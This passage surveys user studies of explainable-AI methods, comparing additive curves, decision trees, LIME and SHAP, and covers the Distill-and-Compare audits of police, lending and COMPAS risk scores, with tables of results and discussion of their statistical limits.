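All the explanations came from distillation. Tan and colleagues mainly compared SAT, the additive student with one curve per feature, with a decision tree of depth 4, the largest that fits legibly on a letter-size page. The tree used the hour, temperature, year, season and type of day, so they gave SAT the same five features. The two were about equally accurate, with errors against the labels of 1.07 for SAT and 1.16 for the tree.

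Later participants saw smaller versions with only hour and temperature, a linear model of two features, or a set of five rules. The percentages imply that the first two groups had 12 people each, the next two had 7 each and the last two had 6 each.

| Result | Five curves | Tree, depth 4 | Two curves | Tree, depth 2 | Linear model | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% | 83% | 0% |
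| Ranked all five correctly | 45% | 0% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Described the daily peaks in demand | 75% | 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Computed the change in prediction | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Found the data error | 33% | 8% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Mean time in minutes | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 14.9 |

The data error was that demand appeared low in spring and high in winter. Four people found it with the curves and one with the tree. If the explanations made no difference, the chance of a gap at least that large would still be about one in three. For the top two features, where the gap was nine people to seven, the chance would be about two in three. The 5.8-minute difference in times is also inconclusive, because its standard error is 4.6 minutes if the reported spreads of 5.8 and 14.8 minutes are standard deviations.

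The result for the daily peaks is much stronger. Nine of the 12 people with curves described the peaks and none of the 12 with the tree did, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Most tree users thought that demand rose until the afternoon and then fell. Part of the reason may be that the tree, which has at most 16 leaves for all five features, does not contain both peaks.

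### Which tasks favour curves

Tan and colleagues based the reference ranking partly on the size of the SAT curves and partly on a standard importance measure for the tree. The resulting order was: hour, temperature, year, season and working day. The most common mistake among tree users was to swap the last two, which 42% did, perhaps because working day appears higher in the tree than season. If those users made no other mistake, accepting either order would raise the tree's score from 0% to 42%, close to the curves' 45%.

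A second score gives partial credit for a nearly correct ranking. The curves averaged 0.94 and the tree 0.89. For comparison, if the score uses the stated weights of 5 to 1 directly, a random order of five features averages 0.86 and a completely reversed order scores 0.72. The overlapping rules, a weak competitor anyway, averaged only 0.27, so their users presumably left features out.

The questions also suit curves. Four of the first five are about single features or the order of the features, and none is about how the effect of the hour differs between working days and weekends, which a tree can show but separate curves cannot.

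Only the fifth question holds one feature fixed and changes another. All seven users of the small tree answered it correctly, but only one of the seven users with two curves did. A gap this large would occur by chance about once in 200 tries. To answer the question, a reader finds two leaves and subtracts with a small tree, or multiplies a coefficient by five with a linear model. With curves, the reader has to read two heights off an axis by eye.

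A reader can calculate correctly from an explanation and still be wrong about the network. In the running example, the explanation 2·x1 + x2² implies that raising x1 by 1 adds 2, but the true rise can be 8. The linear model made the arithmetic easy, but its error was 1.54, and everyone who used it described demand as simply increasing with the hour.

The size of an explanation matters as well as its form. On average, people took about 60% longer with curves for five features than with curves for two, and almost three times as long with the deeper tree as with the small one. However, Tan and colleagues randomised people only within each stage of the study, so comparisons between stages are less reliable than those within one. The study also covers only one network and one dataset, whose hourly peaks anyone who has commuted can easily recognise.

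### Predicting the model's output

A model is *simulatable* if people can predict its outputs. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), the explainable-AI programme of the American defence research agency DARPA defined simulatability as the ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested simulatability in two ways. In *forward simulation*, people predict the model's output for a new input. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input and the model's output for it, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

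In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. Any average improvement beyond the effect of practice should therefore come from the explanations. Hase and Bansal also included equal numbers of right and wrong model predictions, so that people could not succeed by guessing the true label.

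After exclusions, 29 undergraduates took 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The table shows the change in the percentage of correct answers, with 95% confidence intervals, for both kinds of test combined.

| Explanation | What people saw | Income data | Film reviews |
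|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for five features | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.0 ± 9.6 |
| Anchor | A rule that usually gives the same prediction | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| Decision boundary | Steps to an input with the opposite prediction | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 |
| Prototype | A similar training example | +1.7 ± 10.1 | +3.7 ± 9.7 |
| Composite | All four | +0.3 ± 10.3 | +3.8 ± 11.1 |

The only clear improvement in the table came from LIME on the income data, from an average starting point of 71%, but the intervals are too wide to show that LIME beats rules or counterfactuals. When Hase and Bansal grouped the responses by type of test instead, prototypes improved counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points. These two results fell below the usual 5% threshold, and about one of the 20 comparisons in the two groupings would be expected to do so by chance.

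One film review shows how an additive explanation can fail at this task. The network rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive. LIME reported a baseline of 0.91 and five words with weights smaller than 0.04. Subtracting all five weights would leave the score above 0.7, so a reader would expect the rating to stay positive after almost any edit to those words. The altered version replaced three of them, and the rating became negative. LIME had measured the effect of deleting words, but the new words had effects of their own.

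Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME and the composite received the highest ratings in both domains, although the composite brought no clear benefit. On the income data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. The ratings may be related to usefulness, but they are not a reliable basis for choosing an explanation.

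### Data scientists looking for faults

People who build models have the different task of noticing when something is wrong. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then planted several of these problems in American census data and watched 11 other data scientists look for them. Six used the plots of a generalized additive model, and five used SHAP charts for an ensemble of trees.

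| Problem | How it appeared | People who identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Age set to the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Changes over time | A model from 1994 data proposed for current use | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Weekly hours divided at 30, 60 and 90 | 3 of 11 |
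| Hard debugging | Improvements to suggest from 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Filling in the missing values produced a sudden spike at age 38. A feature shape shows such a spike well, yet most participants missed the problem. They found it about as often as participants in the bicycle study found the data error with curves. Displaying a fault does not ensure that readers notice it or understand where it came from. Nearly everyone identified changes over time as a problem, but people hardly need a plot to identify them.

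Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. Few participants could describe the charts accurately, even though they had standard tutorials. Many trusted the tools too much, partly because the tools were publicly available and produced polished visualisations. They also leaned towards deploying a model despite noticing something suspicious, even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less often.

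People had similar problems reading the additive model and the SHAP charts, so misreading is not specific to explanations fitted after training. But the two tools described different models, and groups of five and six people are too small to tell which is easier to read.

### Fraud analysts at work

People rarely have to predict a model's output as part of their work. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts, who approved or declined real online purchases that were hard for a random forest to classify. The analysts first saw only the data, then the data and the model's fraud score, and finally both of these with the six largest attributions. The attributions came from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for trees.

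Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts in a more realistic setting in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). The share of fraud was the actual 15% instead of an artificial 50%, and analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300. One new condition showed attributions for randomly chosen features, and another showed them for irrelevant features, such as the seconds in a timestamp.

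| What the analysts saw | 2021 accuracy | 2021 seconds | 2022 accuracy | 2022 seconds | 2022 revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
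| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the first study, explanations seemed to undo some of the harm done by the score, but the differences between the score alone and the score with explanations were not statistically significant. In the second study, the score raised accuracy and adding explanations did not raise it further. Analysts took significantly longer with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, and the real explanations did no better than the random ones.

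Accuracy is a poor measure here, because approving every purchase would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were right in any condition. The last column gives the revenue lost through mistakes, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would earn. A missed fraud counts as a loss of three times the value of the purchase, and a wrongly declined sale as a loss of 0.8 times its value. None of the explanations changed the lost revenue significantly.

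The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with the score alone, but they referred about as many cases to senior colleagues either way. In interviews, they said the explanations directed their attention to parts of a transaction. They also asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions.

LIME's explanations were also repetitive. In the first study, one feature appeared in 89.7% of them, while TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45.3% of its own. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) measured how well the attributions for fraudulent transactions matched the features analysts consider important. TreeInterpreter scored 2.21, TreeSHAP 2.15 and LIME 2.05, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so this measure did not clearly separate the methods either.

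Three analysts are too few to represent a profession, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order. TreeSHAP was the first explanation they saw and the random features were among the last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by then. The second study is still strong evidence against assuming that explanations help, especially since the same people had seemed to benefit from them under less realistic conditions.

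Research on other tasks has found similar results. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises user studies in which people and AI together did better than AI alone, but explanations of individual predictions did not help significantly more than showing the model's confidence. It also cites a survey that found inconsistent results across studies and attributed the inconsistency mainly to differences in how researchers measure success.

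Most experiments also give people little chance to learn when an explanation is misleading. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) lists ten studies, with 98 measured effects in total, that gave participants feedback on their performance in the main task. Only four of the ten included conditions with explanations. Both reviews cover many kinds of explanation, so they do not show whether additive ones are better or worse than other kinds.

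### Auditing a risk score by comparing curves

Auditors have more time than fraud analysts, and they want to know how a model's risk scores compare with what actually happened to the people scored. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) use two additive models to make this comparison. Their method needs only a set of past cases with features, risk scores and true outcomes, so the auditor never has to query the black box.

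1. Put the scores on the same scale as the outcomes. If the log-odds of the outcome do not rise in a straight line with the score, a fitted increasing curve corrects the score first.
2. Train an additive student on the scores. Tan and colleagues call it the *mimic model*.
3. Train a second additive model, the *outcome model*, on the true outcomes, with the same cases and features.
4. Subtract the outcome model's curve for each feature from the mimic model's curve.
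5. Retrain both models on many random divisions of the data to estimate how much each difference could be due to chance.

Suppose the mimic model's curve for age is −0.2 at 19 and the outcome model's is +0.3. The difference of −0.5 means the score assigns 19-year-olds less risk than their outcomes warrant, given their other recorded features. Being able to subtract the curves is a practical advantage of the additive form, as there is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another.

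Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose workings they partly knew. One was a formula for finding weapons in New York police stops, which adds 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. Given 126,457 stops and 40 features, the mimic model recovered these weights and gave the other features a weight of zero. This was an easy test because the formula is itself additive.

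The second check used a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The data contained 16 features, and the police said the score used eight of them. The mimic model gave importance only to those eight. The unused features, which included race and sex, also had some predictive value in the outcome model. The mimic model was therefore evidently describing the score rather than the outcomes.

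For loans that Lending Club issued between 2007 and 2011, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans from 2007 and 2008, around the time of the housing crisis, than for later ones. Separate curves for mortgage status and year of issue would have missed this interaction. It was much weaker in the mimic model than in the outcome model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender was slow to update its score. But the outcome model learned from defaults that happened after the lender had scored the loans.

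### What the COMPAS audit could not establish

The best-known score in the study is COMPAS, a proprietary estimate of the risk that a person will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained scores and outcomes for fewer than 7,000 people from Broward County in Florida. The two models agreed closely on the effect of previous offences, which gives some confidence in the comparison, but they disagreed on other features:

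- *Age*: the score assigned low risk to people aged 18 and 19, whose actual risk appeared to be the highest. The models also differed above the age of 70.
- *Race*: the score assigned more risk to African Americans, and less to white people, than the outcomes warranted.
- *Gender*: the score assigned more risk to women, and less to men, than the outcomes warranted.

The comparison can't explain these differences. They could come from a lack of data at the extremes, since only 3% of the people were between 18 and 20 and 0.5% were over 70. Interactions could also be responsible. In the outcomes, very young age interacted strongly with gender, the seriousness of the charge and the length of stay. If COMPAS handles such interactions poorly, its overall effect for age may partly make up for them. The age curves would then differ because of interactions that the plots don't show.

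Missing features are a more serious problem. Tan and colleagues test for them by checking whether the mimic model and the outcome model make larger errors on the same people. If the score uses a feature that the auditor lacks, and that feature also predicts the outcome, both models should do worse on the people for whom it matters. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores.

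Two additive models could also share errors because both miss the same interaction. That is unlikely to be the main reason here, because random forests can learn interactions and imitated COMPAS no better. On the COMPAS scale from 1 to 10, the error was 2.02 for a random forest, 2.01 for the additive model and 2.11 for a linear one. A shortage of data was probably not the main reason either, because adding 3,000 more people with scores reduced the error of the additive model with pairwise terms only from 2.00 to 1.98.

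The finding about race therefore describes an association. Among people who look alike in ProPublica's data, COMPAS gave African Americans higher scores than the outcome model did. That could happen because COMPAS uses race, or because it uses features that are missing from the data and correlated with race. Tan and colleagues include race in the mimic model because a score can be biased without using race as an input. The outcomes are also an imperfect standard, because past discrimination may have made African Americans more likely to have a recorded offence. If so, the outcome model would overstate their risk, and the true disparity in the scores would be larger than the curves suggest.
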